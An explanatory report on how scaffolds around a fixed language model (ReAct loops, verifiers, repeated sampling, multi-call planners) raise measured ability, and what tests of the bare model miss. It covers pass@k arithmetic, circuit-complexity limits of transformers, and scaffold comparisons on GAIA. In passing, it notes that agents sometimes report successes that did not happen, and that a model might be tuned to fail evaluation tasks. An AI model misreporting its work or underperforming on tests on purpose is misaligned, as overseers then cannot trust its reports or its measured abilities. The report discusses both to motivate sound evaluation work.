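# How scaffolding changes what a fixed language model can do, and what tests of the bare model miss

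## What a scaffold is, and what it means for an ability to be latent

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Most products built on these models, including coding assistants and research agents, combine the model with a second, ordinary program called a scaffold. The scaffold calls the model, keeps state between calls and determines the next prompt. The same model can score very differently in different scaffolds. This matters to anyone who tests models for useful or dangerous abilities, because a low score may mean either that the model cannot do the task or that the test did not provide the means to do it. People call an ability latent when a test does not show it but a change in the model's surroundings does, though the word covers situations that differ in important ways.

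In this report, the core model is the language model whose weights stay fixed while the structures around it change. The bare model is the core model given a task with a plain prompt and no tools, outside memory or repeated calls.

### One call to a model

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. A single call covers the whole process from request to finished reply. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Conversation state* defines the context window as the maximum number of tokens in a single request,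 counting input, output and hidden reasoning. One 2024 version of GPT-4o has a limit of 128,000 tokens, of which the reply can use at most 16,384.

A model can work through a problem in writing because each new token becomes input for the next. Text that gives intermediate steps before the answer is called chain-of-thought. Many recent models produce it by default, in a part of the output that is often hidden from users. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* lists these reasoning tokens as a third kind, alongside input and output tokens.

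This text works like scratch paper during the call, but none of it remains in the model afterwards because the weights do not change. OpenAI describes each request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation history every time. The user therefore experiences a conversation because a program keeps resending a growing transcript. The developer can also write the model's earlier replies by hand, and the model will continue from them as if they were its own. Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their servers, in which case the company's software keeps the history, not the model.

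### A software bug, with and without a scaffold

Suppose a website lets people log in when they leave the password field empty. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses a bug like this to illustrate how to test a coding agent. The agent's fix has to pass two automated tests, one with an empty password and one with a missing value, along with other checks.

The bare model receives the bug report and whatever code the tester has pasted in. It replies once with a proposed change and gets no feedback on whether the change works. If the faulty check is in a file that nobody pasted, the model can only guess what the file contains. The model can write a request to run the tests, but other software has to execute it, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) points out.

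A scaffold supplies that software. It starts from the same bug report and adds descriptions of tools for reading files, editing files and running commands. The model replies with a request to list the files that deal with login. The scaffold carries out the request, appends the result to the transcript and calls the model again. This cycle of reasoning, acting and observing is called the ReAct loop. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) treats such a loop as the most basic infrastructure an agent can have.

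The transcript serves as short-term memory. A notes file on disk, which the program loads again the next day, serves as long-term memory. When the transcript nears the limit of the context window, the program replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. After each edit, the scaffold runs tests and puts any error messages into the next call. The tests serve as a verifier, a program or model that judges whether a candidate answer is correct. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) explains that a verifier is useful because agents sometimes report a success that did not happen, and nobody notices without a check.

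The scaffold can also start the job ten times from the original code and keep an attempt that passes. This method, called repeated sampling, helps because a model's output varies from run to run. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The verifier affects how often the scaffold keeps a correct attempt. If the scaffold can run the two tests that decide the score, it can find a passing attempt whenever there is one, but with only tests that the model wrote, it may accept a wrong repair.

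For a large codebase, the program may split the job into sub-tasks, such as finding the faulty function, writing the repair and looking for the same mistake elsewhere, and give each its own series of calls and its own transcript. It can also bring in a second model to review the repair or to take over when the first model keeps failing.

A scaffold does not have to be elaborate. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven agent systems and found variants of the ReAct loop in all of them. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has a core of roughly 100 lines, consisting of a loop, one prompt template, one tool (the command line), a list of messages, and limits on cost and steps. OpenAI's Codex has about 1.1 million lines. They judge that most of the additional code in the production systems is for safety, user experience and extensions, which do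 little for task completion.

Some authors use "scaffold" only for what a developer prepares beforehand, such as instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the program that runs the system. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* finds that this distinction does not hold in practice, because the running program keeps rebuilding the prepared part. Here, "scaffold" covers both. An evaluation harness is separate software that gives tasks to an agent and grades the results.

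Mixture-of-experts is also different from scaffolding. The experts are sub-networks inside the model, and a router selects among them for each token within a single call. A scaffold runs outside the model and controls when the model is called and what text it receives.

Scaffolding goes back to two ideas from 2022. Researchers at Google described chain-of-thought prompting, in which worked examples in the prompt led models to write out their steps. ReAct then alternated such steps with actions, such as looking something up in Wikipedia. Coding agents followed. In 2024, SWE-agent provided file viewers and editors designed for models. Barbaste and colleagues trace the phrase "harness engineering" to February 2026.

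### The elicitation gap

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its best performance on a task. In its guidelines for safety tests, METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models, aims for a score that reflects what people could achieve with a plausible amount of further work on the model. Its main reasons are that users of a widely deployed model will try many prompts and tools, a thief or an employee could modify the model itself, and a developer might have adjusted it to fail the particular tasks in the test. METR says evaluators should also try fine-tuning, which changes the weights. Elicitation with fixed weights is a narrower idea that can be defined exactly.

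Let *S* be a set of scaffolds, *B* a budget, and *t* the setup of the test at hand. For a given core model and a given set of tasks,

gap(*S*, *B*) = max { score(*s*) : *s* in *S*, cost(*s*) ≤ *B* } − score(*t*)

The elicitation gap is the best score that any scaffold in the set reaches within the budget, minus the score in the test. If *t* belongs to *S* and fits within the budget, the gap cannot be negative.

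The expression has no value until both *S* and *B* are fixed, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a model repairs each bug in a test with probability 0.1 per attempt, independently each time, and the test allows one attempt, so the expected score is 0.10. Let *S* contain scaffolds that sample repeatedly and use a perfect verifier. With *k* attempts, the chance of at least one correct repair is 1 − 0.9^*k*. The gap is therefore zero with one attempt, about 0.55 with ten (a score of about 0.65), and about 0.89 with fifty. If the same model gets ten attempts but the scaffold has no verifier and must pick one of the ten repairs at random, the score falls back to 0.10 and the gap to zero.

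We can't avoid the choice by letting *S* contain every possible scaffold, because *S* would then include a program that stores the finished repairs and never calls the model. That program scores 100%, so the gap for every model, strong or weak, would be 100% minus that model's test score.

The budget also has to include the time people spend designing scaffolds, not just tokens. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its research on how long a task AI systems can complete, and it treats the resulting figures as lower bounds. This is reasonable because nobody tries every scaffold, and an untried one may do better. But picking the highest of many noisy scores can also overstate how well the best scaffold performs. For this reason, evaluators following METR's guidelines tune on one set of tasks and measure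 on another.

So a statement that a model "cannot" do something is incomplete without an account of how the testers tried to elicit the ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of published AI evaluations, argues that without one, a claim about a model is only a claim about one test configuration.

### Three places a gain can come from

A positive gap shows that a better score was reachable, but not where the improvement came from. There are three possibilities, and their labels were coined for this report.

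A revealed ability is one that the core model already had but did not show, because the prompt did not elicit it or the test setup blocked it. A common example is an assistant that has a working search tool but replies that, as a language model, it cannot use the internet, a problem that one line of instruction fixes.

A composed ability is one that no single call to the model has, but that a program can produce by combining many calls. For example, a program can summarise a document too long for the context window by having the model summarise each chapter in a separate call and then summarise the summaries.

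An imported ability comes from outside the core model. For example, a user asks for today's exchange rate, a search tool finds it, and the model copies the figure into its answer. When a programmer builds the correct strategy for a puzzle into the prompts, part of the solution is imported from the programmer. Contributions from a second model or from newly trained parameters are also imported.

Only revealed abilities are latent in the strict sense, meaning that they are present in the weights and appear under the right conditions. A composed ability is a property of the arrangement of calls, although it depends on the core model being good enough at each part. An imported ability may show little about the model beyond its capacity to use help.

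In its guidelines, METR draws a related distinction between "spurious" failures, which a small, general fix removes, and "real" ones, which have no obvious fix. A failure is spurious if, for example, the prompt accidentally cut off half the task instructions, and real if the model reasoned badly about a difficult technical concept. The spurious category is close to revealed ability but not identical to it, because METR also counts ignorance of the current date as spurious, and a prompt that supplies the date imports a fact rather than revealing an ability. METR also allows that inadequate scaffolding may cause a real failure, so such a failure does not prove that the model lacks the ability. METR called these recommendations informed guesses because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by the method.

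A different approach is to remove the scaffold and see what is left. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) illustrates this with two systems that both score 80% at retrieving facts. One depends on text in its context window, and its score drops to 45% when that window shrinks and 20% when it is gone. The other draws on an external store and gets worse without it, but does not collapse. The paper regards only the second scaffold as a genuine extension of an ability. Removing a scaffold does measure how much a system depends on it, but it is a poor guide to where the ability came from, because composed and imported abilities both disappear when the scaffold does.

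The bug repair example involves all three. Clearer instructions may reveal a skill, separate calls for finding and repairing the fault may compose one, and the tests bring in the judgement of whoever wrote them. Repeated sampling is harder to classify. If one attempt in ten is correct, the model can evidently produce the repair, but the scaffold still needs the verifier to identify the correct attempt.

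### The bare model is seldom bare

Even a plain prompt must be formatted for a chat model, which receives one continuous sequence of tokens with special markers showing where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two models fine-tuned from the same base model that expect different markers, and warns that using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse. If a tester leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it, and the test then measures the formatting error rather than the model's ability.

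Hidden reasoning is a larger complication. Anthropic's documentation shows two of its models answering the same multiple-choice question. Claude Opus 4.5 is given the beginning of the answer and uses one output token to complete it with a letter. The newer Claude Opus 5.5, which reasons by default and does not accept a pre-written beginning, uses 32 output tokens to give the same letter.

Testers cannot always switch off a model's reasoning. *Reasoning*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, lists what happens when someone sets the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra rejects the request with an error. Claude Opus 5.5 accepts the request and reasons anyway, which could easily mislead a tester who did not read the documentation. The default is medium effort for Claude Opus 5.5, high for the older Claude Opus 5, the maximum for Moonshot AI's Kimi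 K3, and no reasoning at all for Mistral Medium 3.5, so two models "at default settings" may be working under quite different conditions. For a multi-agent version of xAI's Grok 4.20, the effort setting controls how many agents collaborate on the answer, so what looks like one call to a model is already a scaffold.

Chain-of-thought inside a single call therefore counts as part of the bare model here, provided the tester states the effort setting, but tools, outside memory and further calls do not.

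Even this definition fails for interactive tasks, because a game or a live computer system responds to each action, and some program has to pass the action on and return the result. METR's minimum for a fair test is the ability to reason in writing, a command line with visible output, and some way to handle tasks that outgrow the context window. The practical baseline for such tasks is therefore a small scaffold like mini-SWE-agent, and the elicitation gap is the difference in performance between two scaffolds.

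Even a small scaffold may not be neutral. Developers now train leading models with particular harnesses, according to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), so a model may do worse in an unfamiliar scaffold for reasons largely unrelated to the task's difficulty. The same paper reports that abilities that once needed a scaffold tend to be built into later models. For example, written-out reasoning was a prompting technique in 2022 and is now a default setting that testers can no longer turn off in some models.

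## Theory: what many calls can compute that one call cannot

A scaffold can repeat the same call and keep a good result, or it can feed the result of one call into the next, so that together the calls carry out a longer computation than the model can in a single call. Simple probability describes the gain from repeating calls, while the gain from chaining them is a question for complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time, memory or circuitry needed to solve them.

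### Sampling and checking

The earlier calculation for a model with a one-in-ten chance of repairing a bug has a general form. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.05, fifty attempts include at least one correct answer about 92% of the time. Testers don't know *p* in advance, so they draw *n* samples, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible groups of *k* samples that contain at least one correct sample. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces this estimator to the paper on OpenAI's original Codex model. If one of ten samples is correct, half of all groups of five contain it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%.

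A correct answer somewhere in the pile is only useful if something can pick it out. Let a verifier accept right answers at rate *a* and wrong ones at rate *b*. Then

P(right | accepted) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

With *p* = 0.05 again and *a* = 0.9, an accepted answer is right only 32% of the time if the verifier accepts one wrong answer in ten (*b* = 0.1), because wrong answers are so much more common than right ones. If it accepts one wrong answer in a hundred, an accepted answer is right 83% of the time. Further sampling doesn't change either number and only raises the chance that the verifier accepts something. With *b* = 0.1, a program that samples up to fifty times and returns the first accepted answer will almost always return one, and that answer will be wrong about two times in three.

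The result also depends heavily on how good the model is, even when the verifier stays the same:

| Chance that one attempt is right | Accepted answer is right, *b* = 0.1 | Accepted answer is right, *b* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 32% | 83% |
| 0.005 | 4% | 31% |

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real code. They took two sets of short programming tasks, used the original unit tests as the verifier, and then ran the accepted programs through much larger test suites. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that failed the larger suites. For some models, accepted programs were less accurate than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no amount of sampling could have closed the gap. Wrong acceptances also became more frequent as the number of attempts grew, because the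 easy tasks were finished early and the hard ones remained. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. The models are old, but the ceiling follows from the formula and applies to any model whose verifier accepts some wrong answers. If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, as with a program that checks formal proofs, the ceiling disappears, and rejecting some right answers only means that more samples are needed.

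### Checking each step

Checks help more when they come early. If a model gets each step of a 20-step task right 90% of the time and any mistake is fatal, it completes the task only 12% of the time (0.9^20). If a perfect verifier checks each step and the model gets three tries, all three fail only once in a thousand, and the model completes the task 98% of the time (0.999^20).

These retries raise the average number of calls only from 20 to about 22, because most steps succeed on the first try. If the program could check only the finished result, it would have to allow about thirty complete runs to reach the same 98%, and would use about eight of them on average, or some 160 steps. An imperfect check still helps. If *a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.1 and the program retries each step until the verifier accepts it, each accepted step is right 98.8% of the time and the whole task succeeds about 78% of the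 time.

Systems that combine a model with search and checking depend on this arithmetic, which assumes that every failure is random and that another try may succeed. If the model misunderstands one of the twenty steps and gets it wrong every time, the task fails even with three tries per step.

### Where the independence assumption fails

The same weakness affects pass@k. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled models up to 10,000 times per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from GitHub, they ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct inside a fixed scaffold with tools for navigating and editing code. It solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. The tests that picked out the successful repairs also decided the score, so 56% is what the system achieves when it can always recognise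 a repair that will pass.

After 250 attempts, 44% of the issues remained unsolved because the chance of success varied widely between issues. If every issue had a 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. If a model solves half the problems in a test with probability 0.1 per attempt and can never solve the other half, its average is 5% per attempt, the same as in the example above, but fifty attempts solve about 50% of the problems rather than 92%.

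Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that failures on each of 128 mathematics problems fell exponentially with the number of attempts, in line with the formula. The average failure rate over all the problems fell far more slowly, because a few very hard problems came to account for most of the remaining failures. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the average failure rate after *k* attempts is 1/(*k* + 1), so cutting the failures to a tenth takes roughly ten times as many attempts.

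Repeated attempts at a single problem, however, are nearly independent. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed five sessions in which a small Llama model answered each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times. After controlling for problem difficulty, they found a correlation between attempts of about 0.0007. They measured only one model at one sampling setting, but the result suggests that the pass@k formula is sound for a single problem but misleading when applied to a benchmark average.

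Without a verifier, a program can still choose the most common answer, a method called majority voting. This fails whenever the model's most likely answer is wrong, and more samples then make the wrong answer win more reliably. In Bay and Yearick's data, at least one sample was correct for 88% of the problems, but the accuracy of voting levelled off at 45%. Brown and colleagues had earlier found a wider gap. When they went from 100 to 10,000 samples of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the accuracy of the best of their selection methods rose from 40.50% to 41.41%. Asking several models to judge doesn't necessarily help much, since they tend to make the same mistakes. Bay and Yearick cite an analysis in which nine judge models were worth about two independent votes.

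Repeated sampling also doesn't help when a single call has practically no chance of success. The Pythia models, which Brown and colleagues suspect saw little code in training, solved none of a set of competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each one. Repetition only gives a model more chances to do what a single call can already do, however rarely, so going further requires calls that use the results of earlier calls.

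### What one pass through the network can compute

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A longer input gives each layer more to compute in parallel, but the number of layers stays the same. This limit makes it hard to carry out a long series of operations in which each depends on the one before.

Complexity theorists describe such limits with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The depth of a circuit is the longest chain of gates between input and output. Three classes of problem matter here:

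- AC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. The number of gates may grow with the input, though only polynomially (as some fixed power of its length). Looking up an entry in a table is in AC0.
- TC0 adds gates that can count, for example by reporting whether more than half of their inputs are 1.
- NL contains the problems that a machine can solve with very little memory, enough to hold a few positions in the input, provided it may guess. A "yes" counts if some series of guesses leads to it.

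The standard example of a problem in NL is reachability, which means deciding whether a set of points (vertices) and one-way connections between them (edges) contains a route from a start *s* to a target *t*. A guessing machine only has to store its current vertex, guess the next one and check that the edge exists. If there are a million vertices, storing one takes about 20 bits. Reachability is also NL-complete, which means that every other problem in NL can be translated into it, and AC0 circuits are enough for the translation.

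Theorists have shown that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0 in one pass. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that essentially all known results without chain-of-thought support this limit. Most complexity theorists believe TC0 doesn't contain all of NL. If they are right, a single pass cannot solve graph reachability in general, as *Let Me Think!* (2025) also argues.

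### A simple search around a simple model

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) turn this into a theorem about scaffolds in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*. Their core model only checks whether there is an edge from *u* to *v*. This is a table lookup, so the model's part is in AC0. The scaffold runs breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from the start. This fits the formal definition in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), where a scaffold is a deterministic controller that takes in text and returns text if it halts.

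Suppose a directed graph has vertices A, B, C, D and E, with edges A→B, A→C, C→D, D→E and E→B, and a program must determine whether a route leads from A to E. The program keeps a list of visited vertices and a frontier, which contains the vertices it reached in the latest round. In each round, it asks the model about every pair of a frontier vertex and an unvisited one.

| Round | Frontier | Questions to the model | Edges found | Visited afterwards |
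|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A→B, A→C, A→D, A→E | A→B, A→C | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C | B→D, B→E, C→D, C→E | C→D | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | D | D→E | D→E | A, B, C, D, E |
| 4 | E | none | none | A, B, C, D, E |

The frontier is now empty and E is on the visited list, so the program answers yes after nine questions, none of which is about routes. Without the edge C→D, the program would find nothing in round 2 and answer no after eight questions.

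Theorem 1 has two parts. First, this procedure always works, and for *N* vertices it needs at most *N*² questions and storage proportional to *N*. Second, if NL is not contained in TC0, no fixed-depth transformer of polynomial size can solve reachability on all graphs, even with a short chain-of-thought, meaning one whose number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

The proof of the second part first shows that a transformer with a short chain-of-thought can solve only problems in TC0. If the input has about a million bits, its logarithm to base 2 is about 20, and with an alphabet of two symbols there are only about a million different texts of 20 symbols. A circuit can contain a separate checker for each possible text, run all the checkers in parallel, and accept if any of them finds a valid text ending in "yes". This takes many more gates but adds only two layers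 of depth. If such a transformer solved reachability, then reachability would be in TC0. Circuits in AC0 can translate every problem in NL into reachability, so joining the two circuits would put all of NL in TC0, which contradicts the assumption.

### How much the theorem proves

Nobody has proved the assumption. This is normal in complexity theory, where many results rest on conjectures that experts find very plausible, and it is probably the least worrying of the theorem's limits.

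A more practical limit is that the theorem concerns the worst case. It rules out a transformer that is right about every graph of every size, but it does not show how often a real model would be wrong or how large the graphs would have to be before it failed. A model could be wrong about some graphs and still be right about nearly every graph that anyone gives it. For small graphs, a big enough fixed circuit could store all the answers, since there are only about 34 million directed graphs on five vertices (allowing edges from a vertex to itself).

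The impossibility also disappears when the chain of thought is long. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering. A logarithmic number adds little, but a number proportional to the input length adds a good deal. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer can simulate any circuit with *T* gates by writing *T* steps. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, according to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026). These problems include reachability, so a transformer could carry out the breadth-first search above by writing down the frontier and the visited list as it goes. Current reasoning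 models write far more than a few dozen tokens, so the impossibility theorem doesn't show that they need a scaffold for this kind of problem.

Merrill and Sabharwal point out, however, that their constructions show what a model could do with some setting of its weights, which doesn't mean that training will find that setting. The chain of thought also has to fit in the context window, whereas a scaffold can keep its records elsewhere.

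*Let Me Think!* compares one long chain-of-thought with many short ones combined by majority vote, on a related problem about connections in graphs. Under a similar conjecture, one chain of polynomial length can solve the problem, but polynomially many short chains cannot. This indicates that making many calls is not enough by itself, and that it helps to carry intermediate results forward, either inside one long call or in a program's memory between calls.

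For questions about latent ability, the theorem's most important limit is that the hard part, the search strategy, comes from the person who wrote the breadth-first search program. Most of the ability is therefore imported, in the terms used here. An ordinary table of edges could replace the language model, and the search would work just as well. The theorem shows that a system can be much more powerful than the model inside it, but it doesn't show that the model had latent ability.

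### A program that does less of the work

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, divide the work differently, using the same program for every task and putting the logic of the particular task in the network. They prove that a single fixed transformer with finite numerical precision cannot imitate every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, on inputs of all lengths. This holds even with chain-of-thought, because the rounded numbers that mark each token's position eventually repeat, and some of the weights the network gives to earlier tokens become so small that they round to zero. The same kind of network can imitate any Turing machine when it runs in a loop with an external memory.

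The negative half of this result is not fully settled. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* reports that transformers with unlimited chain-of-thought can simulate any Turing machine. Qiao and colleagues reply that most such proofs build a different network for each input length, though they also cite constructions that reach universality with constant precision under other assumptions. The disagreement is mainly about which idealisation of a transformer is right, and real tasks have limited length in any case.

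Their experiment is easier to interpret. They gave three models 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. In one condition, the model could reason in writing but had to answer in a single call. In the other, one call chose which operation to do next, a simple program fetched the two numbers, another call worked out the result, and the program wrote it back into the expression. The program did no arithmetic, chose no operations and gave no feedback on whether the model was right.

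On expressions with 30 operators, the scaffold raised accuracy by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. This is a fairly clear example of a composed ability, since the model makes every mathematical decision and the program only organizes the working. On short expressions the scaffold made no difference or lowered accuracy, because every extra call is another chance to make a mistake and nothing checks the results. Over the whole test, GLM4.5-air's accuracy rose from 72.92% to 83.38%. Its mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, but failures such as badly formatted or cut-off output rose from 11 to 90. Qiao and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept, and the models are small by current standards.

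### Can a model learn to do without its scaffold?

If a scaffold adds computing power that the model lacks, then training the model to imitate the scaffold should fail unless the model also gets bigger or has more room to reason. Gai and colleagues tested this prediction. In most of their experiments, the "teacher" was a base model running inside a scaffold. They recorded what the teacher did, trained a "student" on these records, and tested the student alone.

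The first experiments used transformers with about 0.68 million parameters, small enough to train from scratch. One task was to write Dyck strings, which here were sequences of 64 brackets of four types in which every bracket closes correctly. The other was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes a box onto a target, here on a five-by-five grid with up to three walls. Each task also had a shifted version, with different frequencies of bracket types for the Dyck strings and longer solutions for Sokoban.

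One scaffold let the model propose a step and undid it if the chance of finishing correctly had dropped. Another, used only for Sokoban, was A* search, which always expands the position with the lowest sum of moves made so far and estimated distance remaining. The A* teacher solved 99% of the normal puzzles and 98% of the shifted ones. Students of the same size performed about as well as the base model if they started from it, and worse if they learned from the records alone. Using up to twenty times more records, training longer and changing the data mixture made little difference.

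Student size made a large difference. Gai and colleagues trained students from about a seventh of the teacher's size to more than eight times its size. With the backtracking scaffold, the largest students overtook their teachers. With A*, the gap between student and teacher shrank from 65 points to 13 as students got larger, but no student matched the teacher. A simpler scaffold was easier to learn. When the teacher on the Dyck task just deleted the last four brackets after each detected mistake, it scored 99.6% on normal strings and 87.3% on shifted ones, while the best students of the same size scored about 97% and 68%.

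The teachers in these experiments had a lot of outside help. A* search can solve a small Sokoban puzzle without a model. The model only narrowed the choice to two moves at each point, which made the records about 36% shorter. One of the Sokoban verifiers ran its own breadth-first search to check whether the puzzle was still solvable. So a student that falls short is failing to reproduce an algorithm that came largely from outside the base model.

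A third task tested the length of the chain-of-thought. Gai and colleagues trained a transformer of about 2.5 million parameters to evaluate expressions with 20 operations in arithmetic modulo 11, where only the remainder after division by 11 counts. The training examples included only the first *L* steps of each worked solution, followed by the answer. The scaffold sampled 16 candidates at each step and kept one that matched the true solution. With the scaffold, accuracy was high for every *L*. Without it, accuracy was poor for short chains, jumped between *L* = 18 and *L* = 19, and then equalled the accuracy with the scaffold. This fits the theory that a long enough chain can replace a scaffold, although few real systems have a verifier with access to the true solution.

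The last set of experiments used pretrained models and a scaffold without a verifier. Qwen3-1.7B, with its long reasoning mode switched off, solved about 31% of 500 competition mathematics problems in one call. In the scaffold, the model wrote many solutions separately, and further calls merged groups of them into new solutions until one remained. With 85 calls, accuracy reached 43.6%. A student of the same size, trained on the records, levelled off near 36%. Training more of its parameters added little (2.2 points in one comparison), but a student with 4 billion parameters passed the teacher.

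This is the most realistic evidence for the prediction, but it allows other explanations. The larger student probably started from a higher level, so its success doesn't prove that it had absorbed the scaffold's method. The base model also had its long reasoning mode off, and according to the theory, long reasoning could substitute for a scaffold. This form of training didn't transfer the whole gain to a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but the experiment can't show that a lack of computing power was the reason.

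Gai and colleagues then tried the same kind of scaffold on QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained specifically to write Olympiad proofs. On 300 problems of medium difficulty, none of the four small versions, with five to seven calls each, clearly improved on a single call, but a version with 40 calls did. Its records ran to about 1.4 million tokens, more than five times the 262,000-token context window, so they were too long to train a student on. The test used only one run per problem and relied on another language model to grade the proofs, so it could have missed a small benefit. Even so, a scaffold that helps one model may do little for another that is already strong at the task, at least without many more calls.

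## Controlled comparisons: the same model in different scaffolds

The most direct way to measure what a scaffold adds is to run one model in several scaffolds on the same tasks. Comparing published scores from different teams is a poor substitute. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, lists coding results for OpenAI's GPT-4o ranging from 23.2% in SWE-agent to 38.8% in a scaffold called Agentless. Each figure comes from a separate report, so the difference of almost 16 points may be largely due to choices other than the scaffold.

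### What a fair comparison keeps the same

Ideally, researchers would give every scaffold the same weights, tasks, tools and budget, and repeat every attempt several times. Unequal tools can hide the effect of a scaffold's design, because an agent with web search may beat one without it however the two organise their calls. With unequal budgets, the scaffold with the larger budget may do better only because it samples more often. Without repeats, a higher score could be due to luck rather than a better scaffold.

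METR's rule about tuning on separate tasks applies here too. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compares seven harnesses on coding tasks. An automatic optimiser improved one harness with all three models, but it had used the test tasks, and the paper warns against treating the result as a fair win.

None of the studies below meets every condition, and some researchers think a study shouldn't try to. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, argue that a harness's tools and turn limits are part of the scaffold, so they left each harness with its own. This suits someone choosing between finished products, but it is less useful for finding out whether the arrangement of calls matters, since a difference in tools may fully explain a difference in results.

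### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Jason Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* covers five models from three companies. He registered his hypotheses and design publicly before collecting data. GAIA is a benchmark of questions for general assistants that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning, and a program checks the short answers. Starace used 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest, and 86 from Level 2, with three attempts at each question in three scaffolds:

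- ReAct, the basic loop, with a single agent.
- Planner-actor-rater, in which a planner lists the next steps, an actor carries them out with tools, and a rater either accepts the answer or asks for more work, after which the planner revises the list.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a full plan without using tools, and a fresh prompt then gives the plan to the same model to carry out.

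The table gives accuracy at Level 2. The percentages exclude attempts that a software fault cut short. The last column shows the gap when those attempts count as wrong answers.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Gap, in points | Gap if cut-off attempts count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 | 10 |
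| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 | 6 |

Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. At Level 1 this held within the Claude family, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But at Level 2 Opus, the strongest Claude model, had a 28-point gap, the largest in the experiment, and he rejected the prediction.

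No scaffold was best for every model. The planner-then-executor scaffold was the worst choice for Haiku, but it gave Gemini the highest accuracy of any pairing at Level 2 and the lowest cost, about $0.23 per correct answer. Sonnet in the planner-actor-rater scaffold cost $1.20 per correct answer.

The smallest gap in the table, 6 points for GPT-5.5 at Level 2, may be mostly noise. Three equally good scaffolds would still score differently by chance, and the study's margins of error imply a gap of about 4 points between the best and worst. No two scaffolds differed clearly for that model.

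### A software fault and unequal tools

The 28-point figure depends on how one treats the 314 attempts lost to a software fault. Midway through the runs, Anthropic's servers began returning an error code that the company's published software library could not read. The malformed record went back to the server with the next request, which the server rejected, ending the attempt. A patch stopped the crash but did not fix the underlying error.

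For Opus at Level 2, the fault ended 43 of the 258 attempts in the planner-actor-rater scaffold. ReAct used a different web tool and lost none. The arithmetic is short:

- ReAct answered 144 of 258 correctly, or 55.8%.
- Planner-actor-rater answered 180 of 258 correctly, or 69.8%, a gap of 14 points.
- Without the 43 lost attempts, it answered 180 of 215 correctly, or 83.7%, a gap of 28 points.

Counting the lost attempts as wrong assumes that all of them would have failed, while dropping them assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the others. The second assumption is probably too generous. The fault occurred after compaction had removed earlier web addresses from the transcript, so it probably affected long attempts, which tend to be on hard questions. The true gap for this pair of scaffolds is therefore likely between 14 and 28 points.

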